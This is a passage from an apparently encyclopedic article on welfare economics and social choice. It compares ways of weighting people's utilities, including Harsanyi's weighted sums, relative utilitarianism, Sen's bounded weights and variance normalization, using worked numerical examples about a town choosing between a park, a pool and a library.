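This is a good answer to Sen if we accept Harsanyi's conditions for society. Someone who thinks people are too cautious with their own welfare can instead maximize expected total welfare and reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. We could also reject the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for society. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize that two people want can be fairer than giving it to one of them, even if giving it to either would be equally good. Fleurbaey and Mongin treat such objections as more serious than the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

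### Caradonna and Raines's common unit

When Caradonna and Raines compared taxes by treating a percentage change in consumption as the unit, they were applying a more general theory. In this theory, a unit is a way of transforming social states by any amount *t*. Transforming a state by 2 and then by 3 must have the same effect as transforming it by 5, and transforming it by 0 must do nothing. The transformation is a common unit if it raises everyone's utility by the same amount from every starting point:

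*u*ᵢ(state *x* after adding *t* units) = *u*ᵢ(*x*) + *t*, for every person *i*.

Money is a common unit in this sense if each person's utility equals the money they have plus a number that depends only on other things. Caradonna and Raines call a set of utilities comparable if it has a common unit. They prove that, under conditions like d'Aspremont's, comparable units still lead to ranking by totals when a planner considers only such sets.

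#### Shifting probability

A common unit requires a change that everyone likes. In the grant example, no shift of probability between the three projects helps all the residents. But if the town might build nothing, we can help them all by moving probability from that option to the projects.

Suppose the unit is a shift of one percentage point of probability from building nothing to an even mixture of park and pool. This shift raises Ana's expected utility by 0.55, Ben's by 0.50 and Cleo's by 0.30. If these gains count as equal, one point on Cleo's scale is worth 0.55/0.30, or 1.83, points on Ana's. Other mixtures give other weights. The table keeps Ana's weight at 1.

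| Where the probability goes | Ben's weight | Cleo's weight | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to park, half to pool | 1.10 | 1.83 | 210 | 120 | 244 |
| Half to park, half to library | 1.82 | 0.63 | 138 | 192 | 163 |
| Half to pool, half to library | 0.06 | 0.10 | 106 | 16 | 14 |
| 43.5% to park, 35.5% to pool, 21.0% to library | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160 | 110 | 155 |

Each row is one of Harsanyi's weighted sums, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their gain from the shift. When the probability goes to only two projects, the third wins. For example, Ana wants the park and gains little from the pool and the library, so a unit based on those two gives her a large weight, and the park wins.

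The mixture in the last row helps everyone equally when each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 100, so it gives the same result as relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. Caradonna and Raines use lotteries over cash prizes, where such a mixture looks less contrived than it does here because everyone agrees that the largest prize is best and the smallest is worst. Moving one percentage point of probability from the smallest prize to the largest then raises everyone's utility by 1% of its range.

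#### Multiplying probability

Another kind of unit comes from multiplying the chances of every outcome except the worst. Suppose each project has a 10% chance and there is a 70% chance that the town builds nothing. The expected utilities are 11 for Ana, 15.5 for Ben and 16 for Cleo. Doubling each project's chance to 20% doubles them to 22, 31 and 32.

The doubling adds a different number of points for each resident, but it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm of everyone's expected utility. The logarithms therefore have a common unit, and the planner should add them. This is the same as maximizing the Nash product, which is the product of people's utilities when the worst outcome is set at 0, because the option with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product.

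#### How many units there are

Caradonna and Raines prove that, for expected-utility preferences in a sufficiently varied group, every common unit either shifts probability by a fixed amount, multiplies it as above, or does both. This limits Weymark's point about conventions, because squared utilities have no common unit in such a group, even though they would describe each person's ranking equally well.

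This result needs more than three people when there are four options. With only Ana, Ben and Cleo, even the squares of their expected utilities have a common unit by Caradonna and Raines's test. Adding a fourth resident with sufficiently different preferences would rule the squares out.

The result also leaves the choice between units open, and the table shows how much that choice matters. Caradonna and Raines say that further economic or ethical considerations must settle it. Their theory shows when a planner can consistently treat utilities as measured in one unit, but they don't claim that a unit feels the same to everyone. Ben could still reasonably ask why a mixture that helps him much more than Ana should count as an equal gain for both.

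### Weights known only within bounds

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) presented his method for rough comparisons as an alternative to economists' practice of treating welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all. The method keeps only the rankings that hold under every admissible set of weights.

In the Nero example, suppose Nero gains 100 points on his own scale and a million other Romans each lose 10 points on theirs. The fire makes things worse overall unless one of Nero's points is worth at least 100,000 of anyone else's, and no plausible bounds on the weights would allow that.

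In the grant example, the library overtakes the park if Ben's weight rises by just over 9%. More generally, suppose that every resident's correct weight could be up to *f* times larger or smaller than 1. In the worst case for a ranking, the weight of everyone who gains from the higher-ranked option is divided by *f*, and the weight of everyone who loses is multiplied by *f*. The ranking therefore holds as long as *f* is less than √(total gains/total losses).

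| Ranking | Gains | Losses | Largest safe *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park above library | 100 | 95 | 1.03 |
| Park above pool | 150 | 100 | 1.22 |
| Library above pool | 100 | 55 | 1.35 |

The library beats the pool even if every weight is wrong by a factor of 1.34 in either direction. At that level of uncertainty, the park can't be ranked against either, although it has the highest total in the original table. Narrower bounds give a more complete ranking, and the ranking is complete when *f* is 1. If *f* has no limit, one project ranks above another only if it helps someone and harms nobody.

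An incomplete ranking is better than a false one, but if the bounds leave several projects in contention, the town still has to choose between them by some other method, such as a lottery or a vote. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) also defend incomplete rankings, but for disagreements about how much inequality matters in decisions such as climate policy.

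#### Where the bounds might come from

Sen's method needs someone to decide which weights are admissible. Pivato thinks people already have some practice at rough comparisons, because they compare their present and future selves when they choose an education or a therapy that will change what they want.

Pivato suggests that each person might make reliable comparisons with people whose minds are like their own. If these local comparisons are consistent, we could join them into chains that connect very different people. But the errors could compound. If each link might be wrong by 5%, a chain of ten could be wrong by 63%. This would still be accurate enough for the Nero case, but not for the choice between the park and the library.

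### When errors average out

Individual errors can matter less in a large population. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) extends Lerner's argument about incomes to any choice where we don't know the correct weights. He assumes that each person's weight averages 1 and is independent of everyone else's. He also allows the reported utilities to contain errors that average zero and are independent between people.

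Suppose a population chooses between two policies by adding up its reported utilities with equal weights. The chance that the chosen policy's true average utility is more than δ below the best is less than *p* if the population is at least

8(*M*²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/(*p*δ²).

Here σ_c² is the variance of the weights, σ_ε² is the variance of the errors in reported utility, and *M*² is an upper limit on the average squared utility. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, *M* is 5, σ_c² is 1 and σ_ε² is 5. With 600,000 voters, the chosen policy has at least a 99% chance of being within 0.2 points of the best. Pivato gets a similar result for relative utilitarianism, which treats everyone's utility range as equal in size. The unknown weights are then the true sizes of those ranges.

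Suppose the town has equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Cleo, and their utilities are accurate but their correct weights vary independently around 1. If the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the library is really better than the park falls quickly as the town grows:

| Number of residents | Chance that the library is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
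| 300 | 8% |
| 3,000 | less than 0.001% |

The town can get this benefit without finding out anyone's weight, but only if the errors are independent, so that overestimates for some residents tend to cancel underestimates for others. If everyone like Ben has the same error, and the same is true of everyone like Ana and everyone like Cleo, the chance stays at 45% however many residents there are.

The errors could easily be related in this way. Income, age and upbringing influence which projects people like, and may also influence how much they have at stake. If people who like swimming tend to have 10% more at stake than others, the library is better than the park in a town of any size. People can also share errors in predicting the projects' effects. If a misleading brochure makes everyone overrate the park by 2 points, its average is 2 points too high, more than its true lead of 1.67 points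 per person.

An error that multiplies everyone's weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The errors that matter are those linked to what people prefer. Pivato explicitly assumes there are no such links when he shows that the Borda count, which uses only people's rankings, can approximate the ranking by total utility. With three options, this works in large populations if the utilities behind each ranking come from the same symmetric distribution, and people with one ranking don't generally have stronger preferences than people with another. He leaves the question of whether real populations meet such conditions to empirical research.

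## Range normalization: everyone's best counts 1 and worst counts 0

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. The best-known way of choosing them is to give everyone's utilities the same range. Range normalization replaces each of a person's utilities *u* with

(*u* − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are that person's utilities for their worst and best options. The rule of adding up these scores and choosing the option with the highest total got the name relative utilitarianism from Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*. The idea is older. Arrow discussed it in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan.

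The lottery questions behind the grant example already put each resident's projects on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), so we only have to divide the figures by 100. Ana's score of 0.10 for the pool, for example, means that she considers the pool just as good as a 10% chance of the park and a 90% chance of the library.

| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
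| Ben | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Cleo | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.55 |

The park wins, and tripling Ben's original figures no longer changes the result, because (165 − 0)/(300 − 0) is still 0.55. If a resident values all the projects equally, the formula divides by zero, so the usual practice is to score every project 0 for that person.

### Three claims behind the same formula

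People who use the formula may be making a claim about fact, about fairness or about convenience.

The factual claim is that the gap between best and worst really is the same size for everyone. Hausman argued that preference theorists must accept this, and he counted it against their theory. The claim is hard to believe when the decision is small. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) cites an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a rich person and a poor person face gambles over $1. The formula gives both a range of 1, though the dollar probably matters more to the poor person.

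The fairness claim is that we should *treat* the gaps as equal, whatever their true sizes. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, critics have mostly attacked the factual claim, while defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal were making the fairness claim. Karni and Weymark also make the fairness claim, treating people as having equal capacities for wellbeing "even if they do not". They cite Robbins's remark that equal capacity is an ethical postulate. If someone discovered an objective scale of welfare, relative utilitarianism would not maximize the total on that scale. Karni and Weymark accept this because they don't think differences in people's capacities should affect the decision.

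The third claim is only that we need some common scale to make the calculation possible. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) surveys the reasons computer scientists give for normalizing, mostly with a related scale on which each person's utilities add up to 1. Some reasons are ethical. Normalizing gives everyone an equal say, and it measures the share of their greatest possible happiness that each person gets. Others are practical. The result no longer depends on the units people use, and nobody can gain by multiplying all their numbers by ten. Without some limit on utilities, researchers are also unlikely to be able to prove that a voting method always achieves a reasonable share of the best possible total. Sometimes the scores have a separate meaning, such as the probability that a person will like an item.

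Aziz adds a reason that doesn't require comparing people. Suppose a method always achieves at least half of the highest possible normalized total. Then no option could give everyone more than twice the utility they get from the method's choice, because that option's total would be more than twice as high. This remains true if we multiply anyone's utilities by a positive number, since we compare each person's utility only with their own. But the guarantee is weak, because all three of the town's projects meet it. Each is someone's favourite, so no other project could be better for that person.

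### Karni and Weymark's proof

Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's assumptions. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference between the lotteries' expected scores on that person's 0–1 scale. If the difference is 0.2, the preference is as strong as the person's preference for moving 20 percentage points of probability from their worst option to their best.

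Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom applies only when two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent. If Ana prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* exactly as strongly as Ben prefers *q* to *p*, then society must be indifferent between the two lotteries. Karni and Weymark limit the axiom to two-person conflicts because we can be more confident in our ethical judgements about such conflicts.

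To apply it to the grant example, we need the option of building nothing, which scores 0 for everyone. Let *p* be an 82.7% chance of the park and a 17.3% chance of nothing, and let *q* be a 50.4% chance of the pool and a 49.6% chance of the library.

| | Expected score under *p* | Expected score under *q* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.827 | 0.050 | +0.777 |
| Ben | 0.000 | 0.777 | −0.777 |
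| Cleo | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0 |

The proof then takes four steps:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's scores, with positive weights.
2. By the impartiality axiom, society is indifferent between *p* and *q*, so their weighted sums are equal. Cleo's scores are the same under both and cancel out, which leaves 0.777 × Ana's weight = 0.777 × Ben's weight.
3. Ana and Ben therefore have equal weights.
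4. The same argument works for every other pair of people, so all the weights are equal, and dividing by the common weight leaves the plain sum of scores.

The proof needs a suitable *p* and *q* for every pair of people. Harsanyi's assumption of Independent Prospects guarantees that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Suppose Ana prefers one of her lotteries by 0.4, and Ben prefers one of his by 0.1. We replace Ana's preferred lottery with a 25% chance of it and a 75% chance of her other lottery, which reduces her difference to 0.1. Now let *p* give equal chances of this mixture and Ben's less preferred lottery, and let *q* give equal chances of Ana's less preferred lottery and Ben's preferred one. Ana prefers *p* by 0.05, Ben prefers *q* by 0.05, and everyone else is indifferent.

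The proof is valid, but the equal weights come from the way Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference. In the earlier example, Ana's and Ben's ranges were 20 just-noticeable steps each and Cleo's was 25. If we measured strength of preference in those steps instead, the same proof would give Cleo's 0–1 scores 1.25 times the weight of the others', and the library would beat the park by 1.80 to 1.75.

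Karni and Weymark defend their measure as natural and easy to compute, but concede that their arguments for it are contentious. Those arguments give some reason to use differences in probability instead of, say, their square roots. They don't show that Ana's whole range should count as much as Ben's. That claim depends on the ethical postulate of equal capacity.

### Other derivations of equal weights

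Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a society's resources. A dictatorship here means giving everything to one person. Suppose having nothing is worth 0 to everyone, while having everything is worth 10 to one person and 40 to another, each on their own scale. If the two dictatorships are equally bad, 10 times the weight on the first person's utility must equal 40 times the weight on the second's. Each person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to their utility from having everything.

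Peitler and Schlag (2024) use a similar step in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. They imagine options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. Their axioms imply that society is indifferent between these options, so everyone's range must have the same weight.

Edi Karni's earlier derivation, from 1998, compares levels of welfare instead of strengths of preference. As Karni and Weymark describe it, he assumes that two people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their own best outcome and otherwise get their own worst. Suppose Ana has a 70% chance of her best outcome and Ben has a 40% chance of his. Society must be indifferent to swapping their chances, so an extra 30 percentage points counts the same for both. This comparison requires that different people can face different lotteries, which isn't possible when everyone gets the same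 park.

#### Redundant options

Dhillon and Mertens look for a rule that works for every combination of preferences. They weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the strength of preferences affect the ranking. They replace Arrow's condition on pairs with one about redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options.

Suppose the town adds a fourth project, a small park with a paddling pool, which every resident considers as good as a coin toss between the park and the pool. If they all later decide it is as good as a 70% chance of the park and a 30% chance of the pool, the ranking of the original three projects must not change.

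Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof. Like Binmore, they infer the exchange rate between two people's gains from an official's choices, but they measure the gains as shares of each person's range. Besides the Pareto condition, Börgers and Choo use three axioms:

- **Separability:** the exchange rate between Ana and Ben depends only on their own preferences. The official can't give Ana extra weight because her preferences differ from everyone else's.
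- **Invariance:** Ana's exchange rates stay the same if she changes her mind only about a redundant option. Together with separability, this prevents the official from giving her less weight for what the official considers bad taste.
- **Anonymity:** if people swap preferences, they swap weights too.

Invariance is stronger than it seems. We can turn any preferences Ana might have into any others by changing her score for one option at a time, always keeping a second option at 1 and a third at 0. By separability, the other residents' preferences don't affect Ana's weight, so we can choose them freely at each step. If we make the others indifferent between those three options, the changing option is redundant and, by invariance, Ana's weight stays the same. Her weight is therefore the same whatever her preferences, and by anonymity it equals everyone else's.

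Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They present their axioms as a possible description of how an official chooses and do not argue that officials *should* choose this way.

Dhillon's earlier result of this kind, in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, has an error. It combines anonymity and a weak version of Arrow's condition with an axiom about groups. This axiom, as Börgers and Choo explain it, requires the same ranking whether we combine everyone's preferences at once or combine them within smaller groups first. Börgers and Choo found a counterexample to one of the results Dhillon's characterization relies on, and they don't know whether it can be repaired.

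#### When people disagree about probabilities

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the rule to people with different beliefs. Society averages people's probabilities and adds their range-normalized utilities. The main new axiom, restricted monotonicity, applies when someone who was indifferent between all plans forms a preference. If society was indifferent between two plans and this person comes to prefer one, society must prefer it too. The axiom applies only where the person's new probabilities for each plan's outcomes match society's.

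Adding some details to Brandl's example shows the reason for this restriction. A plan will produce a garden if the summer is dry and a pond if it is wet. One resident loves gardens and is 90% sure of a dry summer, while another loves ponds and is 90% sure of a wet one. Both give the plan an expected utility of 0.9. A plain lawn is worth 0.9 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If both thought the chances were even, the plan would be worth only 0.5 to each, and both would prefer the lawn. They like the plan for incompatible reasons, so their support for it is weak evidence that society should choose it.

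Brandl also describes rules that become possible when we drop one of the axioms:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Restricted monotonicity | Each person's weight depends on everyone's preferences |
| Independence of redundant plans | People get more weight if their preferences are close to a fixed set |
| Indifference if everyone is indifferent | An imaginary person with fixed preferences gets a vote |
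| Continuity | A group with identical preferences counts for more or less than its size |
| Anonymity | One named person counts double |

Some of these rules are clearly unattractive. But anonymity requires society to ignore everything about people except their preferences, so someone who thinks that the worst off or the most needy should have more weight will reject it as it stands.

### Mild tastes and desperate needs

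Suppose we knew Joan's and Karl's utilities on a common scale. Joan badly needs a clinic and would also benefit a lot from a bus route. Karl mildly prefers a playground and doesn't care about the rest.

| | Clinic | Bus route | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan's utility | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Karl's utility | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total utility | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Joan's normalized score | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
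| Karl's normalized score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Total normalized score | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Karl's mild taste for the playground counts as much as Joan's need for the clinic. It also counts four times as much as her wish for the bus route, even though the bus route would help her more than the playground would help him. Her score for the bus route is low only because she needs the clinic even more. People with several strong wants often have this problem, because their other wants are scored relative to the strongest one. Karl's influence would be the same if his preference for the playground were a thousand times weaker, and would disappear only if he became indifferent between all the options.

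When there are just two options, everyone with a preference scores their preferred option 1 and the other 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority voting. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example from Pearce in which four children could each have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but a fifth child would die. With only these two options, the extra toys win by 4 to 1.

Peitler and Schlag suggest including options possible in other circumstances, such as the death of one of the other four children. If dying scores 0 and having 1,001 toys scores 1, having 1,000 toys might score 0.999. Saving the fifth child then scores 4 × 0.999 + 1 = 4.996, and the extra toys score 4. This gives the right answer because each child's scale now includes death, and one toy matters little compared with staying alive. But the result now depends on which possibilities we include, and relative utilitarianism has no rule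 for where to stop.

### Equal say and equal welfare

Defenders can reply that the rule gives people an equal say and isn't meant to measure their welfare. In an election, a voter who barely cares has the same vote as one whose livelihood is at stake. On this view, Karl has as much right as Joan to influence what the town builds, and officials don't have to judge whose life would improve more.

Peitler and Schlag's example of a monopolist shows how giving everyone an equal say differs from counting dollars. The firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or the government can make it charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is what people would be willing to pay minus what they do pay.

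| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Each student's normalized score | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Each adult's normalized score | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A single price gives consumers a larger total surplus. On the normalized scale, where 1 means getting the product at its production cost (zero in this example), a single price lowers each student's utility by 0.19 and raises each adult's by 0.08. With equal numbers of students and adults, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices. It favours a single price only if fewer than about 29% of the customers are students, whereas total surplus doesn't depend on the share of students.

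A defender can answer the charge that the rule measures welfare badly by appealing to equal say, but then can't claim that the park, with its total of 1.60, produces the most welfare. And someone who thinks Joan should have a stronger claim than Karl because she needs the clinic won't want them to have an equal say on this question.

Sen objected in 1970 that other scales are just as fair. For example, we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities add up to 1, which treats everyone's average as equal instead of everyone's best. The park would still win in the grant example, by 1.28 to 0.98 for the library. But if Ben's figure for the library were 70 instead of 55, range normalization would choose the library, by 1.70 to 1.60, and the other scale would choose the park, by 1.28 to 1.04. Both scales give each resident an equal say in some sense, and Aziz uses the comparison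 with voting to explain the scale on which utilities add up to 1.

The condition on redundant options is a reason to prefer range normalization. If the town lists the original park twice, each resident's best and worst scores stay the same, but the sum of that resident's utilities changes. On the scale Sen describes, the library would then beat the park by 0.81 to 0.75. This is a good reason not to use that scale when someone can add duplicates. It doesn't show that equal ranges are fairer to Ana, Ben and Cleo, and range normalization also has problems when the town adds options that aren't redundant.

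### Equal marginal utility at a poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a different way of matching people's scales. They consider how to distribute income and make an extra pound worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. If *z* is the poverty line and *u*ᵢ′(*z*) is the rate at which person *i*'s utility rises with income there, society maximizes the expected value of

Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) / *u*ᵢ′(*z*).

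Their main objection to range normalization concerns people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose incomes can range from £0 to £90,000 and the poverty line is £10,000. Lena is neutral about risk, so her utility is proportional to her income. Mo is more cautious, and his utility is proportional to the square root of his income. Lena has £8,000 and Mo has £15,000.

If we take £1,000 from Lena and give it to Mo, Lena loses 0.011 of her range and Mo gains 0.013 of his. The transfer is therefore an improvement under relative utilitarianism, even though Lena is below the poverty line and Mo is above it. On Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale, Lena loses 1 and Mo gains 0.80, so the transfer makes things worse.

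Fleurbaey and Zuber derive the formula from Harsanyi's framework and the principle that moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, provided neither crosses the line. Suppose Lena is just below the line and Mo is just above it. The principle requires an extra pound to count for at least as much when Lena gets it. If they change places, it must count for at least as much when Mo gets it. At the line, the pound must therefore count equally for both. The derivation assumes that nobody enjoys risk. They also show that extending the principle to every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one violates the Pareto condition, unless everyone has the same attitude to risk.

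They also argue that caution is a burden when people face risk. On the 0–1 scale, an income of £15,000 scores 0.17 for Lena and 0.41 for Mo. If an injury made Lena as cautious as Mo without changing her income, her score would rise from 0.17 to 0.41, and a government that maximized the total might want more injuries. If we set both people's utility at the poverty line to 0, Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale gives Lena 5.0 and Mo 4.5 at £15,000. Mo scores lower than Lena at every income except the poverty line, where they are equal.

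The two scales can also lead to very different distributions of money. If there is enough to bring everyone up to the poverty line, Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule does so. Relative utilitarianism can give almost all the money to one person if people's attitudes to risk differ in certain ways.

There is some evidence that illness makes people more cautious, which lowers the value of an extra pound to them when they are above the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule would therefore give them less than full compensation for their medical costs. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that this can seem harsh, since people who are already ill would also have less to spend on other things.

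The rule also needs a poverty line and a single quantity, such as income, that everyone can have more or less of, so the town can't use it directly to choose between a park, a pool and a library. The town would first have to convert each project into an equivalent income for each resident, and then defend its poverty line to residents who would prefer a different one.

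## Variance normalization and other statistical scales

Range normalization uses only a person's best and worst options. It treats Ana, whose second choice is barely better than her worst, in the same way as Cleo, whose second choice is more than halfway up her scale. Other rules take every option into account. They calculate a statistic that reflects how a person's utilities are spread out, and divide the utilities by it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare range normalization with five alternatives:

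- Max-mean normalization divides by max − mean, the distance from a person's average utility to their highest.
- Mean-min normalization divides by mean − min, the distance from the lowest utility to the average.
- Median-deviation normalization divides by (1/*n*) Σ |*u*(*x*) − median|, the average distance of the *n* options from the person's middle option.
- Mean-difference normalization divides by the average of |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)| over all pairs of options.
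- Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, √[(1/*n*) Σ (*u*(*x*) − mean)²], which gives everyone a variance of 1.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned max-mean normalization to show that the choice of range was arbitrary. Mean-min normalization is another form of Sen's proposal to set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. When the worst option scores 0, a person's utilities over *n* options add up to *n* times their mean, so the two rules rank the options identically if everyone has the same number of options.

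| | Ana's divisor | Ben's divisor | Cleo's divisor | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Max-mean | 63.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 2.86 | 2.23 | 3.28 |
| Mean-min | 36.7 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 3.85 | 2.21 | 2.94 |
| Median deviation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 4.80 | 3.30 | 4.65 |
| Mean difference | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 2.40 | 1.65 | 2.33 |
| Variance | 45.0 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 3.68 | 2.67 | 3.78 |

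Ana's mean utility is 36.7, and her three utilities differ from it by 63.3, −26.7 and −36.7. The average of the squared differences is 2,022, so her standard deviation is the square root of that, 45.0. The park's total is then 100/45.0 from Ana plus 60/41.1 from Cleo, or 3.68.

The library now beats the park because Ana's weight has fallen. Ben's points count 10% more than hers and Cleo's 9% more. All three residents have a range of 100, but the variance of three options is smallest when the second choice is halfway between the other two and grows as it moves towards either end. Ben's and Cleo's second choices score 55 and 60, while Ana's scores 10. The rule reduces her weight because she regards the pool and the library as almost equally bad, not because of any evidence that she cares less about the park.

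If two people's utilities have the same range, variance normalization can make one person's points count more than the other's. The difference is at most about 15% with three options, but with 200 options one person's points can count ten times as much. Median-deviation and mean-difference normalization always agree with range normalization when there are three options, but can differ from it when there are more.

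### Four patterns of preference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write mainly about moral theories. Someone unsure which theory is true might score each option under every theory, multiply the scores by the theories' probabilities, and choose the option with the highest total. But the theories' scores have no common unit either. The paper treats this problem as formally analogous to comparing people's utilities, and its abstract claims that variance normalization gives "all individuals or theories" equal say.

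They begin with four types of theory. These lists of six utilities illustrate the types, and the table shows how much weight each rule gives a theory relative to a bipolar one.

| | Utilities | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Median deviation | Mean difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
| Bottom-heavy | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
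| Bipolar | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outlier | 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.73 |

The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the two should have equal weight. They therefore reject max-mean, which gives the top-heavy theory five times the weight of the bottom-heavy one, and mean-min, which does the reverse.

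One objection to range normalization concerns bipolar and outlier theories. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. She could save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad according to the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are according to utilitarianism.

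If Sophie's family has four members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth about 4/20,000,000,000 of the utilitarian range. She should then tell the truth if she thinks there is more than a one in five billion chance that absolutism is true. Variance normalization gives absolutism less weight because absolutism puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other.

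This reasoning is less convincing when the lists describe people. Suppose one resident wants any of the three projects on her side of the river and doesn't care which, while another loves one project, hates one and is lukewarm about four. Variance normalization gives the second resident 1.73 times the weight of the first. The extra weight compensates him for having less at stake in most of the choices the town could face, but that seems a poor reason to favour him when the town is choosing between his favourite project and one of hers.

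### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then offer two arguments for variance normalization, each based on a way of making "equal say" precise. People who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the result, so one way is to measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference.

With three projects, we can treat a person's utilities as the coordinates of a point in space. Ana is at (100, 10, 0), and points such as (20, 20, 20) represent indifference. By ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the nearest point of indifference to Ana is (36.7, 36.7, 36.7), where each coordinate is her mean. Her distance from it is

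√(63.3² + 26.7² + 36.7²) = 77.9.

Ben's distance is 70.8 and Cleo's is 71.2. These distances are √3 times the standard deviations, so making everyone's distance equal also makes everyone's variance equal. (The paper describes the distance as equal to the standard deviation, but the missing factor of √*n* is the same for everyone and doesn't affect the result.)

Other definitions of distance lead to other rules:

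| How we measure distance | Point of indifference nearest to Ana | Ana's distance | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (36.7, 36.7, 36.7) | 77.9 | Variance |
| Sum of the three differences | (10, 10, 10) | 100 | Median deviation |
| Largest of the three differences | (50, 50, 50) | 50 | Range |

Infinitely many distances lie between these, each with its own rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight-line distance because it is the only one in the family that treats all directions in the space alike. They admit that this preference is partly mathematical taste and that the argument isn't enough on its own.

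They also describe a theory's say as credit that it spends on moving away from indifference. This picture arguably fits the sum of the differences better than the straight-line distance. If moving one option by 10 points uses 10 credits, we might expect moving two options by 10 points each to use 20, but the straight-line distance is only 14.1. The argument does count against max-mean and mean-min, since neither corresponds to a distance of this kind.

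### Equal influence on a close decision

The other argument uses voting power, which is the chance that a person's vote decides an election if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt this to theories by asking what happens when someone becomes very slightly more confident in one theory. For people, we can imagine adding one voter to a very large town.

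Suppose the town adds up everyone's points, and that the gap between any two projects before Ana votes is equally likely to be anything up to 5,000 points in either direction. Ana prefers the park to the library by 100 points, so her vote changes the result between them if the library is ahead by less than 100. The chance of this is 1%. She prefers the park to the pool by 90 points, which gives her a 0.9% chance of deciding between those two. She prefers the pool to the library by 10 points, which gives her a 0.1% chance.

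| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between pairs of projects | 100, 90, 10 | 100, 55, 45 | 100, 60, 40 |
| Average chance of deciding the result | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Average expected benefit, in points | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A resident's chance of deciding the result is proportional to the gap between their utilities for the projects. So if equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, we should give everyone the same mean difference, which the residents already have.

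But a person also cares how much they gain by being decisive. Ana's expected benefit is 1% of 100 points for one pair, 0.9% of 90 for another and 0.1% of 10 for the third, which averages 0.61 points. Because the gap affects both the chance and the gain, the expected benefit is proportional to the *square* of the gap, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance. Dividing Ana's numbers by about 1.1 brings her expected benefit down to Ben's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider expected benefit the more natural measure. Only variance normalization is supported by both of their arguments, so they conclude it is the best statistical scale.

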